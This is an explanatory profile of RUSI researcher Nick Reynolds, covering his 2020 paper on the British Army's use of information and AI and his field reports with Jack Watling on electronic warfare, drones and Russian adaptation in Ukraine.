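# Nick Reynolds, land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute

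## Education, post at RUSI and first research

Nick Reynolds is the Research Fellow for Land Warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He studies how armies train, equip themselves and fight on land. He usually writes with Jack Watling, a colleague at RUSI. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they have written some of the most quoted field reports on the war. Reynolds has also written alone on the British Army's use of information and artificial intelligence, and on the future of tanks and ground robots.

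### Studies and career

Little information about Reynolds's career is public. According to his RUSI profile, he holds a BA in War Studies and an MA in Conflict, Security & Development, both from King's College London. As a student he was Head of Operations of the KCL Crisis Team, which organises large crisis simulations. Participants play governments, armies or other parties to an invented emergency, and have to react as the organisers make it worse. Before joining RUSI he worked for Constellis, a private security company.

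RUSI does not say when Reynolds earned his degrees, what he did at Constellis or for how long, or when he joined the institute. It lists no military service or doctorate. The footnotes to his *Performing Information Manoeuvre Through Persistent Engagement* cite interviews he held in London in October 2019 with officials of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, so he was doing research for RUSI by then. He was a Research Analyst when the paper came out in June 2020 and has since become a Research Fellow, though RUSI does not say when.

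His stated research interests are land power, wargaming and simulation. Land power is a state's ability to use an army to take and hold ground and to influence the people who live there. In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides, and rules or umpires determine the results. The Crisis Team was good preparation for wargaming.

### RUSI and its land warfare researchers

A group of officers and politicians led by the Duke of Wellington founded RUSI in 1831, according to its *Our Heritage* page. The institute describes itself as the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It is a registered charity with its own building on Whitehall, the London street of government ministries. At the end of March 2025 it employed 118 people, 66 of them researchers, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025). Over the previous 12 months it issued more than 100 publications, as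 well as daily commentaries, and its staff and work featured in more than 45,000 news articles.

Its income that year was £16.6 million, 74% of it from research, so the institute depends mainly on projects with outside funding. RUSI's *Funding* page says the institute receives no core government funding, meaning a standing grant not tied to particular work, but governments do pay for specific pieces of work. The Charity Commission's register entry, *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies*, lists 20 government contracts and six government grants for the year to March 2024, worth about £2.4 million in total, or roughly an eighth of that year's income. Defence companies also pay to be members. RUSI's membership list includes Leonardo, the Italian arms and aerospace group, and Supacat, which makes military vehicles.

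Declassified UK, a news site critical of British foreign and military policy, counted newspaper articles mentioning RUSI over two years. It found 106 in the *Guardian* and *Observer*, 66 in the *Telegraph* titles and 28 in the *Times* and *Sunday Times*, many of them quoting RUSI staff on Ukraine. It found none that mentioned who funds the institute. This seems a fair complaint, though more against the newspapers than the researchers. RUSI publishes a list of its funders, and Reynolds states in the introduction to his 2020 paper that the British Army commissioned it. People who see only a quotation in the press usually cannot take that into account.

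RUSI also "adopts no corporate view", according to its funding page, and the opinions in its publications belong to the people who sign them. When a newspaper reports what "RUSI says", it is usually reporting the views of one or two named researchers. A paper under Reynolds's name alone is therefore the best evidence of what he thinks. He also shares responsibility for the conclusions of a joint paper, but readers can't tell from it which of them began with him.

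He works in the Military Sciences group, which covers land, sea and air warfare, cyber operations, space, and how governments buy weapons. According to RUSI's *Land Warfare* page, the group's land team does fieldwork on current conflicts and assesses how new technologies and military ideas would affect a future battlefield. The researchers work closely with the British Army and its allies. They study the equipment, training and operations of likely enemies and use that knowledge in the army's wargames.

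Every wargame needs an opposing force, the players who take the enemy's side. If British officers play it by British habits, the exercise mostly tests the army against itself. A researcher who knows how a particular enemy organises its artillery, or how much initiative it allows junior commanders, can make the opposing force behave more like the real one. RUSI has a Red Team Project on the subject ("red team" is the usual name for people who argue or play the enemy's part). RUSI does not list the games Reynolds has taken part in.

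The team has close ties to the army. Its staff has included a major with the title of Chief of the General Staff's Visiting Fellow (the Chief of the General Staff is the head of the British Army), and retired generals hold honorary fellowships. These ties give researchers access to people and exercises that an academic would struggle to reach. They also mean that the army is the team's subject, audience and sometimes client.

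### Counterinsurgency and high-intensity war

In 2019 the *RUSI Journal* published an article by Reynolds on what counterinsurgency can teach about high-intensity war. Counterinsurgency is the fight against armed groups that live among a population and avoid open battle. British troops spent most of their time in Iraq and Afghanistan on it. In high-intensity war, two well-equipped armies use most of what they have against each other, and both must expect to lose people and equipment faster than a counterinsurgency force ever has to plan for.

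The two kinds of war place different demands on an army. High-intensity war depends on combined arms, in which infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and other branches work together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Infantry can clear a building but has little protection. A main battle tank, a heavily armoured tracked vehicle with a large gun, can destroy what its crew can see and survive hits that would kill infantry, but its crew see badly at close quarters. Artillery reaches much further but needs somebody to find its targets. All of them rely on radio and satellite navigation, which an enemy can attack through electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating signals), though few insurgents could do that to a Western army.

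Uncrewed machines have complicated matters further. A drone, which military writers also call a UAV, is an aircraft with no crew on board, flown by a remote pilot or its own software. An FPV drone is a small, cheap one that the pilot steers through its camera, and it usually carries an explosive. An uncrewed ground vehicle is the equivalent on land. A machine's degree of autonomy is how far it can carry out a task without a person steering it at the time.

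British troops in Afghanistan had control of the air, mostly reliable communications and large fixed bases. Habits formed under those conditions could be fatal against Russia, so an officer might understandably want to forget counterinsurgency altogether. That would also mean losing what soldiers had learned over twenty years about fighting in towns and working with foreign troops. Counterinsurgency and conventional war are also less distinct than the labels suggest. The recapture of the Iraqi city of Mosul from Islamic State took 90,000 troops nine months, and some of their formations suffered casualty rates above 40%.

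Reynolds later returned to the Afghan war in *Retaining the Hard-Won Lessons of Britain's Afghan War*, a RUSI briefing note he wrote with Watling, O'Neill and at least four others. They argue that commanders must build supply and repair into a plan from the start, because supply arrangements added later may impose conflicting demands on the force. They also expect any force to meet enemy capabilities that nobody foresaw. Even where the military once built an answer to a threat, institutional pressures make it unlikely that enough of it will be available when the force needs it. They advise entering a war already expecting to set up structures for adapting. None of this depends on the enemy being an insurgent, so the lessons also apply to other kinds of war.

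### The partnership with Jack Watling

Watling is more senior than Reynolds and much better known. He is now Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences, and according to RUSI's profile of him, he has worked extensively with the Ukrainian armed forces, as well as in Iraq, Mali and Rwanda. His doctorate was on British policy towards civil wars in the early twentieth century. He began as a journalist and has written for Reuters, the *Guardian* and *The Atlantic*, according to the author notes on the bookseller Abbey's website. His own books include *The Arms of the Future* (2023), on new weapons and close combat.

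Reynolds and Watling were writing together nearly two years before the invasion of Ukraine. On 10 March 2020 RUSI held an off-the-record conference on information manoeuvre, the British Army's concept for using networks, intelligence, cyber operations, influence and security to gain an advantage. They published their observations on the conference a month later in *Integrating Information Manoeuvre* (2020).

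Watling and Reynolds's first long work, *War by Others' Means* (2020), came out that November in RUSI's Whitehall Papers series. Routledge published it as a 116-page book, which some catalogues date to 2021. It covers partner force capacity building, in which one state, the patron, trains, advises and equips another force, the partner, to fight for aims they share. Western governments had come to like this approach. In the campaigns against Islamic State, local forces took most of the losses. The Syrian Democratic Forces alone lost more than 11,000 people, while Western casualties at Mosul and Raqqa were in the tens.

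Watling and Reynolds wanted to know why such missions so often fail, and why armies keep repeating the same mistakes. Their cases run from British support for the Arab Revolt of 1916 to the training of Malian forces since 2012. They count Allied help to anti-Bolshevik forces in Russia and American training in South Vietnam as failures, and British support to Oman in the Dhofar rebellion as a clear success. They used archives and histories for the older cases, and interviewed trainers, trainees, diplomats and ministers for the recent ones.

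Watling and Reynolds chose to study closely the missions with enough evidence to judge, then searched the records of several dozen others for anything that would contradict their conclusions. This check is sensible but limited, because sparse records are unlikely to contain contradictory evidence. They also judged success by the patron's aims, so a mission could count as a success even if it left the partner's country worse off. The research began in August 2015, and the interviews from 2017 and 2018 cited in the introduction are Watling's, so he probably gathered much of the evidence before Reynolds joined the work.

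A serving artillery officer set out their recommendations in *#WavellReviews* (2020), on the British military writing website Wavell Room. A patron may want to build up a state's military institutions, help a partner beat a particular enemy, gain influence over the partner's decisions, or reduce the cost and political risk of acting itself. It should choose a partner with political legitimacy, a shared enemy and good diplomatic relations, and above all one that accepts the changes on offer. Training should begin with specialists such as snipers, mortar crews and anti-tank teams, because a few of them can noticeably improve a whole unit. The patron should reform the wider institution later, once the partner is fighting better, and should improve the existing military culture without trying to replace it.

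The paper recommends that special forces go in first to assess the partner and earn its respect, then hand most of the teaching to conventional troops and return from time to time. Because army careers make long postings difficult, it suggests lending the partner contracted trainers who could stay for years. Weapons should arrive early as a gesture of goodwill, then in small, regular amounts, so that there is less of a surplus to end up in the wrong hands. The effort should last at least a decade, and even then the patron should not expect exactly the result it wanted.

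Governments may find this advice hard to follow, because they choose partnered operations largely for being cheap and carrying little political risk, while a ten-year commitment with trainers living alongside the partner is expensive and politically risky. Watling and Reynolds accept that a patron may therefore have to take on fewer missions. They also warn that a well-trained army in a weak state can become too strong for the rest of the government, so a mission that succeeds militarily can make the country less stable. A long commitment is also not enough by itself. The Afghan army collapsed in August 2021, nine months after the paper came out, even though the United States and its allies had been training it for nearly two decades.

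James Bryant, in *Land Power Library*, a review series of the Australian Army's research centre, recommended the work as clear guidance for running such missions, though he doubted that the Australian Army was large enough to follow the British and American models. On his reading, Watling and Reynolds attribute the low Western casualties to the coalition's skill in preparing and committing its partners. Their introduction suggests a less flattering reason, which is that after Iraq and Afghanistan, Western governments doubted they would have political support for these operations unless they shifted much of the risk to others.

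The reviewer at Wavell Room had a more substantial objection. He thought that the authors warned against seeing capacity building only in military terms but sometimes did so themselves. In his view, they undervalued the diplomatic gains from a training mission, which are real but hard to measure. Their own analysis gives his objection some support, since they acknowledge that a mission can fail to build an effective force and still serve a purpose, for instance as cover for gathering intelligence or gaining influence.

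## The 2020 paper on information and artificial intelligence

In June 2020, RUSI published *Performing Information Manoeuvre Through Persistent Engagement*, which contains Reynolds's fullest known statement on artificial intelligence. AI takes up only a few of its nearly 60 pages. Most of the paper is about how the British Army should gather, share and protect information, and use it to influence people.

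The army's Directorate of Information commissioned the work in 2019. Reynolds reviewed the existing literature and drew on six months of consultations with officers, officials and people in the security industry, from countries including Britain, the United States, France, Israel and Ukraine. He calls the paper "largely theoretical" and says it does not rest on fieldwork or empirical research. He reports no trial of an AI system in a headquarters, so his claims about AI are predictions that rest on his reasoning. Reynolds wrote the June paper alone, after publishing a conference report with Watling on the same army concept that April.

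"Persistent engagement" in the title means keeping small teams abroad for long periods to train partner forces and get to know the population. Reynolds gave the main role to 6th (UK) Division, a new formation for capacity building and irregular warfare. He thought the army needed such teams partly because of a problem with computers.

### More data than anyone can use

Reynolds started from a 1998 observation by the military writer Robert Leonhard that computers produce information as well as process it. The codebreaking machines of the Second World War reduced a mass of possibilities to a few usable answers. Reynolds argued that computers and sensors now produce far more information than they can process. During the campaigns that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military coped by adding analysts, and hundreds might support a single brigade-sized force. They needed large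 bases, which a well-armed enemy could easily find and hit.

Moving the data is also difficult. An F-35 combat aircraft or an Ajax, a British armoured fighting vehicle, can collect far more data than it can safely send to a headquarters. Radio links have limited capacity, and transmissions can reveal the sender's position. Reynolds concluded that a single database holding a complete picture of the battlefield is "illusory". Each crew or machine must choose what to send, so the headquarters will see only part of what is happening.

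Somebody must therefore decide which data matter, and Reynolds thought this required people in direct contact with the place and its inhabitants. A camera can count the people outside a building, but telling a market day from a militia gathering takes some knowledge of the town. He wanted people in forward positions to work closely with those in the rear who decide what the computers collect.

Reynolds applied the same reasoning to decisions under mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them work out how to achieve it. He imagined a British training team abroad. If the team comes under fire, its leader is almost certainly allowed to shoot back. If an influential local person attacks the team on social media, the leader probably has to ask a distant headquarters for permission to reply, and a busy officer there may think the matter trivial. Meanwhile the story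 spreads, and the population may turn hostile enough for somebody to attack the team physically. Reynolds wanted team leaders to be given permission in advance. He recognised the common worry that the person on the spot may be rash or lack the wider picture, but thought waiting could be the greater risk.

His case against the central picture is stronger if vehicles have to send raw data than if they can send conclusions drawn from it. A vehicle whose software can recognise a tank can send a grid reference instead of video. Enough of these short reports could give a headquarters a useful picture, though never a complete one. Reynolds himself expected machines to share selectively, so much depends on how well software can choose what to send.

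### What AI might change

Experts disagreed in 2020 about how much to expect from AI. Reynolds cited Sean McFate, a sceptic who thought AI could barely manage basic cognitive tasks, and a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who believed the technology was nearly mature enough for practical use. Reynolds leaned towards Brundage's view, though he noted that AI had not yet had an effect at scale. He expected it to be useful first for automating small parts of people's jobs, which would let fewer staff run a headquarters.

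A larger change would follow if AI could process information faster than the world produces it. Reynolds thought this would transform targeting, because armies were hard to find in a complicated environment but easy to destroy once found. It might also let commanders plan from accurate predictions of people's behaviour instead of estimates. He doubted this was close. Many of the behavioural tools then on sale used unscientific methods, such as the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types.

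Reynolds thought AI was far more likely to create a huge amount of new data than to bring order to the data that already existed. He offered no measurements to support this and, somewhat inconsistently, also suggested that the contest between producing and processing information might be settled within a few years. He concluded that there would be too much data, and inferred that human judgement about what to look for would matter more than ever. That seems right even if his forecast was wrong, because a machine that could read everything would still need someone to tell it what the army was trying to achieve.

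### Trust and the resupply example

Reynolds's most concrete example is an AI that helps a commander resupply a unit. It uses reports of stocks and consumption, forecasts of future consumption, the known positions of friendly and enemy forces, and route maps. It then suggests several courses of action, each with an estimate of the risk. Reynolds wrote that an AI would in theory develop its own questions about the data, whereas a conventional program uses questions set by its designer. This makes it harder for a commander to know what the AI has taken into account.

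An AI might need five minutes to prepare such a plan when the staff would need four hours by hand. But if the commander then has the staff verify every stock report, enemy position and route behind the AI's answer, that work takes another four hours and the unit saves no time. Reynolds concluded that the tool is useful only if the commander trusts it enough to accept its conclusions. Whether the army adopts AI would then depend less on what engineers can build than on whether soldiers will trust it with their own lives and those of their subordinates.

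The choice is less stark than Reynolds suggests, because checking an answer often takes less time than producing one. A commander could confirm that the bridge on the recommended route is still standing, look up the few reports that most affect the risk estimate, and have the staff recheck one plan in ten from the beginning. These checks would catch many errors and keep most of the time saved, so Reynolds's argument applies only to a full recheck every time.

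Reynolds wrote that before users can trust AI, they need some understanding of it and need to see it work in realistic training, with an opponent jamming their signals. A commander has to be confident that the AI will give sensible answers when the data are complete and cope when an enemy has blocked or corrupted some of them. As an example of what an enemy can do to military software, he cited reports that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence infected a phone app that Ukrainian artillery crews used to process targeting data. The Ukrainians did not notice for more than a year, and the Russians used what they collected to direct fire at Ukrainian guns.

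Reynolds also saw that the army could not explain its systems to everyone. Soldiers are more likely to trust an AI if they know how it works, but an enemy who knows how it works can fool it. In his example, the German artist Simon Weckert gathered 99 mobile phones on a bridge, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Weckert could do this without hacking anything because he knew that the service treats a cluster of slow phones as a queue of cars. An enemy who knew that a resupply AI avoided roads with heavy radio traffic could leave a few cheap transmitters beside the safe road and wait for the convoy on the other one.

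Reynolds does not resolve this problem. In his conclusion he asks for widespread understanding of the AI's architecture at every level of the army. That is a lot to ask, and it would give an enemy many people to learn from. It might be better to teach most soldiers when a system tends to fail. That would reveal less about its design and probably help them more, since knowing how a neural network is built does little to help someone judge whether a particular answer is correct.

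Reynolds warned against "blind adoption", but most of his argument treats too little trust as the army's problem. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 suggests that too much trust is also a danger, although the comparison is not his. The British campaign group Drone Wars, in its article *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed officials said that some US staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, their targeting system, and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. The strike killed at least 157 people in a building that had been walled off from the neighbouring military site for at least nine years.

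If the officials are right, the staff readily trusted Maven but did not understand it well enough. This weakens the idea that the main difficulty is persuading soldiers to accept an AI's conclusions. It also provides a better justification than Reynolds offered for his demand that users understand AI. He wanted them to understand the system so that they would trust it, but understanding can also help them recognise when they should not. Staff who knew what Maven checked and what it did not might have looked at the age of the intelligence themselves.

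### Timing and speed

Armies often want better information so that they can decide faster, and the British Army's operating concept promised to deter enemies by doing so. The idea goes back to John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster should leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Reynolds accepted that this can work, citing the fall of France in 1940. But he thought armies had come to treat speed as decisive in itself, and that acting at the right moment matters more.

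He supported this with cases from military history. In Mogadishu in 1993, American special forces made decisions faster than the Somali militia, but were slow to grasp that rocket-propelled grenades could bring down their helicopters, and left them circling over the target for 40 minutes. Egypt's army was slower than Israel's in 1973, yet surprised it by crossing the Suez Canal after an elaborate deception. Israel had similarly deceived Egypt in 1967, when its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feigned indecision at a press conference immediately before the attack.

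Reynolds disagreed with a US Army study group about the more recent case of Mosul. The group thought that information operations there had been too slow to keep up with the battle. Reynolds replied that the Iraqi force, with Western support, was already at least as quick as Islamic State, and that fighting through a defended city is slow however well the attacker manages information.

Reynolds wanted British forces to be fast enough that opponents would not regularly outpace them, and otherwise to concentrate on finding or creating brief opportunities and denying them to the enemy. This affects when to use electronic warfare. Jamming an enemy's radios at the first chance may cut off a valuable source of intelligence. It may also make deception useless, because a commander who has been tricked into changing the plan cannot send new orders to troops he has lost contact with.

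These cases show that the faster side can fail, but not how often it does, because Reynolds chose them to illustrate his point. Good timing is also much easier to recognise afterwards, and the paper offers no reliable way to tell in advance whether an officer who waits is showing judgement or merely hesitating. Speed also helps a force use an opportunity before it passes, and Reynolds calls it a vital component of success. His argument is most useful as a warning about judging AI planning tools, because cutting a planning session from hours to minutes helps little if the commander then acts at the wrong time.

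### Training without reliable communications

All of this depends on communications, and Reynolds thought the army was training badly for losing them. From interviews at the defence ministry's research laboratory, he reported that units routinely practised and tested only their main method of communication. Modern systems are so complicated that signallers have little time to learn an alternative. Large exercises make this worse, because the other units may feel they have wasted their time if the network fails. The army therefore tends to keep it running, and learns little about how it would cope without it.

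Reynolds recommended taking equipment and communications away from units during exercises. The army could do this immediately, whereas it is hard to simulate a capability it does not yet have. He also wanted a network that could send data by several routes, such as military radio or the civilian internet, so that a unit that lost one link would not have to rely entirely on improvisation. Commanders would have to decide which connections were essential, and protecting those connections might mean changing where their troops moved.

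Reynolds returned to the subject in a 2021 *RUSI Journal* article, *Getting Tactical Communications for Land Forces Right*, arguing that armies would have to refine their technology, training and practices together to manage communications on a modern battlefield. Watling made a similar argument in his 2023 RUSI paper, *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*. He thought it a mistake to design one architecture for every military need, and wanted command systems to lose performance gradually and predictably under jamming. He also argued that headquarters must disperse to survive long-range fire, and that they can do so only by automating much of their work. This is a stronger reason to use AI than saving staff time, because a headquarters that does everything by hand may be too large to hide.

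The army has made slow progress with its radios. *Upgrading the British Army's Tactical Communications*, by another RUSI researcher, Noah Sylvia, describes how a £395 million contract to open up the ageing Bowman radio system to new hardware and software failed to produce a laboratory-tested design by December 2020. The ministry and the contractor negotiated for three years before they ended the contract, and Bowman will now stay in service until some time between 2031 and 2035. In The i Paper's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026), Sylvia warned that some of the armed forces' essential programs are decades old and "don't connect to each other". An AI like the one in the resupply example would need stock reports, troop positions and maps from several such programs at once, though Sylvia was not discussing Reynolds's paper.

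## Reports on the war in Ukraine with Jack Watling, 2022 to 2025

Reynolds based his 2020 paper mostly on theory and consultation, but he and Watling based their Ukraine reports on fieldwork in the country. They worked there in six separate months of 2022 and returned in 2023. They interviewed soldiers and officials, watched units at work and examined captured Russian equipment. Some of the reports also had Ukrainian co-authors.

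### Before and after the invasion

Watling and Reynolds (2022) published *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, their first long report on the crisis, on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion. Reynolds was still a Research Analyst at the time. *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* drew on interviews with Ukrainian officers and intelligence officials, and on visits to units in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014.

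Watling and Reynolds focused mainly on Russia's covert preparations. Their sources told them that the FSB, a Russian security service, had expanded its Ukraine team in July 2021 into a directorate of around 200 officers. The directorate surveyed Ukrainians about their local politicians, and in December it began holding wargames with the commanders of Russia's airborne troops. They concluded that Russia was working out who might help it run occupied towns and who would lead resistance.

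They were less successful in predicting the fighting. They expected that Russian air power would pin Ukrainian units in place and that artillery and armour would then quickly overrun them. They wrote that, by most assessments, Kyiv would be surrounded within days. But they added that Russia's success would depend on its covert forces breaking resistance in the cities, and that it would otherwise face urban fighting. In April, after the Russian retreat from Kyiv, they acknowledged in RUSI's *Operation Z* that they had feared the destruction of Ukraine's conventional army. They now thought Russia was preparing for a long war, which proved correct.

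Watling and Reynolds made the mistake despite good access. Ukrainian intelligence officers could tell them a lot about what Russia intended, and anyone could count the tanks on the border, but neither kind of information showed how badly Russian units would carry out the plan.

### Jamming and the artillery war

By summer the war had become an artillery contest in Donbas. In *Ukraine at War*, published on 4 July, Watling and Reynolds (2022) estimated that Russia was firing about 20,000 heavy howitzer shells a day against Ukraine's 6,000. Ukraine could not match that volume, so it needed to find Russian guns and ammunition stores and hit them with fewer, more accurate weapons before they moved. Watling and Reynolds's main finding was that Russian jamming made this too slow.

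Ukrainian drone crews had two ways of looking for a Russian battery, both with serious drawbacks. One was to fly with a live video link. But a truck-mounted Russian jammer, the Shipovnik-Aero, needed about 25 seconds to analyse the control signal of a drone it had not encountered before, and about two seconds for one it had. It then cut the link, and could make the drone's automatic return function land it at a spot the Russians chose. Russian direction-finding equipment could also locate the crew's ground station so that artillery could shell it.

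The other way was to send the drone along a preset route without a live link and study its pictures when it came back. The drone was more likely to survive, but the guns might have moved by the time it returned, or might never have been on its route. Jamming of satellite navigation also made it hard to work out exact coordinates from the pictures.

Watling and Reynolds saw a drone on a preset flight meet no serious interference, while the next one, flown with a command link, came under electronic attack as soon as it neared Russian positions. Two flights are limited evidence, but Ukrainian engineers and intelligence officers described the same problem, and the timings came from a technical examination of the jammer. Ukrainian drones lasted about seven days on average.

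They recommended that Ukraine's allies send rocket launchers to destroy ammunition depots, and homing devices that would let explosive drones find jammers by their transmissions. Most jammers took 25 to 40 minutes to set up, so merely forcing one to move would give Ukrainian crews time to work. Their advice on rockets proved sound that July, when Ukrainian guided rocket strikes wrecked Russian ammunition stocks and headquarters, forcing Russia to change how it supplied its guns.

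The July report ends with a list of weapons for Ukraine's allies to supply. Many of the people interviewed for it were Ukrainian officers who wanted those weapons, so they had a reason to emphasise problems that Western equipment could solve, though they may still have been right. RUSI's *Ukraine at War* project page describes its researchers as working alongside the Ukrainian armed forces, and the team had no comparable access to the Russian side. It did have some Russian documents, and one, dated 6 June 2022, advised commanders to jam satellite navigation continuously, which supports what the Ukrainians said.

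The researchers' findings also depend on which units they get to visit. Watling and Reynolds made this criticism of American commentators, who they argued had too high an opinion of Ukraine's sergeants because they mostly met a few excellent brigades. In many other units, Watling and Reynolds found mobilised civilians who debated their orders with the commander. This produced inventive plans in a company of perhaps a hundred soldiers but was unworkable in a brigade of several thousand. They reported this weakness even though it was unflattering to their hosts.

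### How long drones lasted

Reynolds and Watling wrote their next report, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), with Lieutenant General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and Oleksandr Danylyuk, two Ukrainians who had both taken part in wartime decisions. They now had much better data, the Ukrainian General Staff's own records for February to July, and could explain why Kyiv had survived. Russia had deceived Ukraine about where the main attack would come and gained a 12:1 advantage in forces north of the capital, but it had kept the plan so secret that its own troops were unprepared. Two Ukrainian artillery brigades did more to stop those troops than the anti-tank missiles that had made headlines.

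According to the records, about 90% of the drones that Ukraine used in the period were also destroyed. A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, survived around three flights on average, and a fixed-wing drone around six. Only about a third of missions succeeded. These averages suggest that a quadcopter completed roughly one useful mission before Ukraine lost it. That could still be worth the money if the mission found a howitzer and the drone cost less than a few shells.

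The four authors concluded that every kind of unit needed drones, and that most drones should be cheap enough to lose. They argued that Britain should classify drones as munitions instead of aircraft. British artillery faced fewer administrative restrictions on firing live shells over a civilian road than on flying a drone over the same road to see where the shells landed. They also wanted jammers spread across the army, since Britain had only two electronic warfare regiments, which would leave most troops without protection.

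Stephen Hoadley, a political scientist at the University of Auckland, described the report as the Ukrainian experience "interpreted through a British Army lens". Hoadley (2022), in *Lessons from Ukraine the West should learn*, still considered it a valuable interim account. The description is fair, as the final chapter explicitly sets out lessons for the British military. This British focus also affects which lessons the report includes, since an army that expects strong air support may not need the same mix of drones and artillery as Ukraine.

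The November report used better data than the July report but disclosed less about its sources. The July report had footnotes identifying interviewees by letter and job, such as "a Ukrainian general officer". The November report has none, because much of the source material was secret, and its authors ask readers to treat it as "testimony". They considered Ukrainian losses when judging which tactics worked, but could not publish them. Two of them had also helped make some of the decisions the report describes.

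Without notes, outsiders cannot resolve an apparent discrepancy in the artillery figures. In the summary, Russia has a 10:1 advantage in volume of fire by June. In the main text, Russian guns in the Donbas offensive fire around 20,000 rounds a day and Ukrainian guns rarely more than 6,000, a ratio nearer 3:1. There may be a good explanation, since one figure could include rockets or cover only the worst sectors.

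The November report covered only conventional fighting. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds covered sabotage, subversion and espionage in a 2023 report, *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*. They argued that the invasion was meant to complete a long covert campaign, the subject Watling and Reynolds had started with. In a further report in February 2024, the three warned that Russia had an interest in creating crises outside Ukraine, particularly in the Balkans, and in worsening political divisions in European countries about to hold elections.

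### Russian adaptation

In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) described a Russian army that had learned a lot since its failure outside Kyiv. Ukraine was preparing a major offensive in spring 2023, and many people in the West still judged the Russian army by that failure. Watling and Reynolds wrote the report in Ukraine from field notes, after interviews in April and May with members of ten brigades and with staff officers. To avoid generalizing from a few striking anecdotes, they mostly reported points on which soldiers from different parts of the front agreed.

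The Russian army had stopped sending large, mixed battle groups forward. It now probed Ukrainian lines with teams of two to five poorly trained men, many of them prisoners or recently mobilised civilians. Ukrainian soldiers who fired on these teams gave away their own positions, which Russian snipers and artillery could then attack. Tanks seldom tried to break through and usually fired from a distance. Their crews fitted material that hid the vehicle's heat and preferred to fight at dawn and dusk, when a tank's temperature is closest to that of its surroundings. Reynolds also wrote his own paper on the future of the tank that year.

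Russian electronic warfare had changed quickly. In July 2022 Watling and Reynolds had reported that the Russians needed about two hours to decrypt messages from the Motorola radios that many Ukrainian units used. Ten months later it appeared to take almost no time. Ukrainian officers recalled a Russian headquarters overhearing a Ukrainian request for an artillery strike and warning its troops. Russia now had about one large jammer for every 10 km of front, fewer than in Donbas the previous summer, but Ukrainian forces believed that each platoon of ordinary Russian infantry had at least one anti-drone device.

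Russia was also coordinating its drones and artillery better. When assault troops attacked the village of Artemivske in December 2022, one drone watched for Ukrainian artillery and another for reinforcements. A third flew ahead to look for ambushes, and a fourth stayed above the troops so their commander could follow the attack. The commander could order the attached artillery to fire on whatever the drones found, or pass the target to a higher headquarters. Such links allowed Russian guns to fire within three to five minutes of a drone finding a target.

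Watling and Reynolds judged that the Russian army was good at solving immediate problems but poor at anticipating new ones. Both sides were continually adapting, in a learning cycle that Reynolds has put at about six weeks, so any description of their tactics would soon be out of date. They also expected Russian units to lose their coordination if Ukraine could break through and keep them moving. Ukraine's 2023 offensive did not achieve a breakthrough, so it never properly tested this expectation.

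Reynolds and Watling left Ukrainian tactics out of *Meatgrinder*, along with any detailed account of which Russian tactics worked best, because publishing either could have helped Russia. This was reasonable a few weeks before an offensive, but it makes the report better evidence of what Russian troops were doing than of how well it worked.

### The figure of 10,000 drones a month

*Meatgrinder* estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, which became the paper's most widely repeated number. Forces News, in *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*, attributed all of these losses to Russian electronic warfare and anti-drone weapons. Watling and Reynolds had made the narrower claim that Russian interference with satellite navigation was "contributing" to losses at that rate.

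The difference matters because an army can lose a drone in many ways. A pilot may fly it into a tree, its battery may run out on the way back, or Ukraine's own jammers may bring it down, a danger the November report had warned about. *Meatgrinder* does not divide the 10,000 by cause or separate small shop-bought quadcopters from larger military aircraft. It also does not say whether the total includes drones that crews deliberately crashed into a target. Ukraine needed better radio links if jamming caused most of the losses, but better-trained pilots if crashes did.

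According to its footnote, the estimate came from three sets of anonymous interviews, whose sources included an officer on the Ukrainian General Staff and a senior officer who made assessments for Ukraine's international partners. The second officer's involvement makes it somewhat less likely that the figure was skewed in Ukraine's favour, although the partners may have got their own information from Kyiv. Watling and Reynolds do not publish the underlying count or a range of uncertainty.

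A rough calculation suggests that Ukraine could have lost 10,000 drones a month. That is about 330 a day along a front of roughly 1,200 km. If each drone survived three to six flights, as in the first months of the war, Ukraine would have been making 1,000 to 2,000 flights a day, or one or two per kilometre of front. That is not many for an army that used drones to find targets, correct artillery fire and watch its own trenches. But 5,000 losses a month would also be plausible by this calculation, so it does not confirm the higher figure.

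Watling, Reynolds and their two co-authors had already explained in the November report why they published numbers that outsiders could not check. They thought an imperfect study was more useful than a fully sourced one that came too late, because governments had to decide quickly what to buy and how to train. This is a good reason to publish a rough estimate. The 10,000 figure was accurate enough to show that an army planning to buy a few hundred expensive drones had misunderstood the war, but Forces News used it to measure how well Russian jammers worked, which required a more accurate figure.

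### The failed offensive of 2023

*Meatgrinder* appeared about two weeks before the Ukrainian offensive began. It urged Ukraine's allies to help with clearing mines, finding Russian guns and training whole units to attack together. British instructors were teaching recruits individual skills. Watling and Reynolds wanted the course extended by a couple of weeks so that recruits could also practise in companies, even if fewer of them could be trained. In September 2023, they published *Stormbreak*, a report on the offensive, which was still under way.

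In July 2024, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds published a fuller account in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*. The plan was to concentrate 12 brigades on a 30 km front in the south. That is one brigade for every 2.5 km, although some would have waited behind the others to exploit a gap. In 2022, a Ukrainian infantry company had typically spread out over 3 km, because Russian drones and artillery made it dangerous to gather in larger numbers. The offensive therefore required Ukraine to mass troops on a large scale, which it had learned to avoid.

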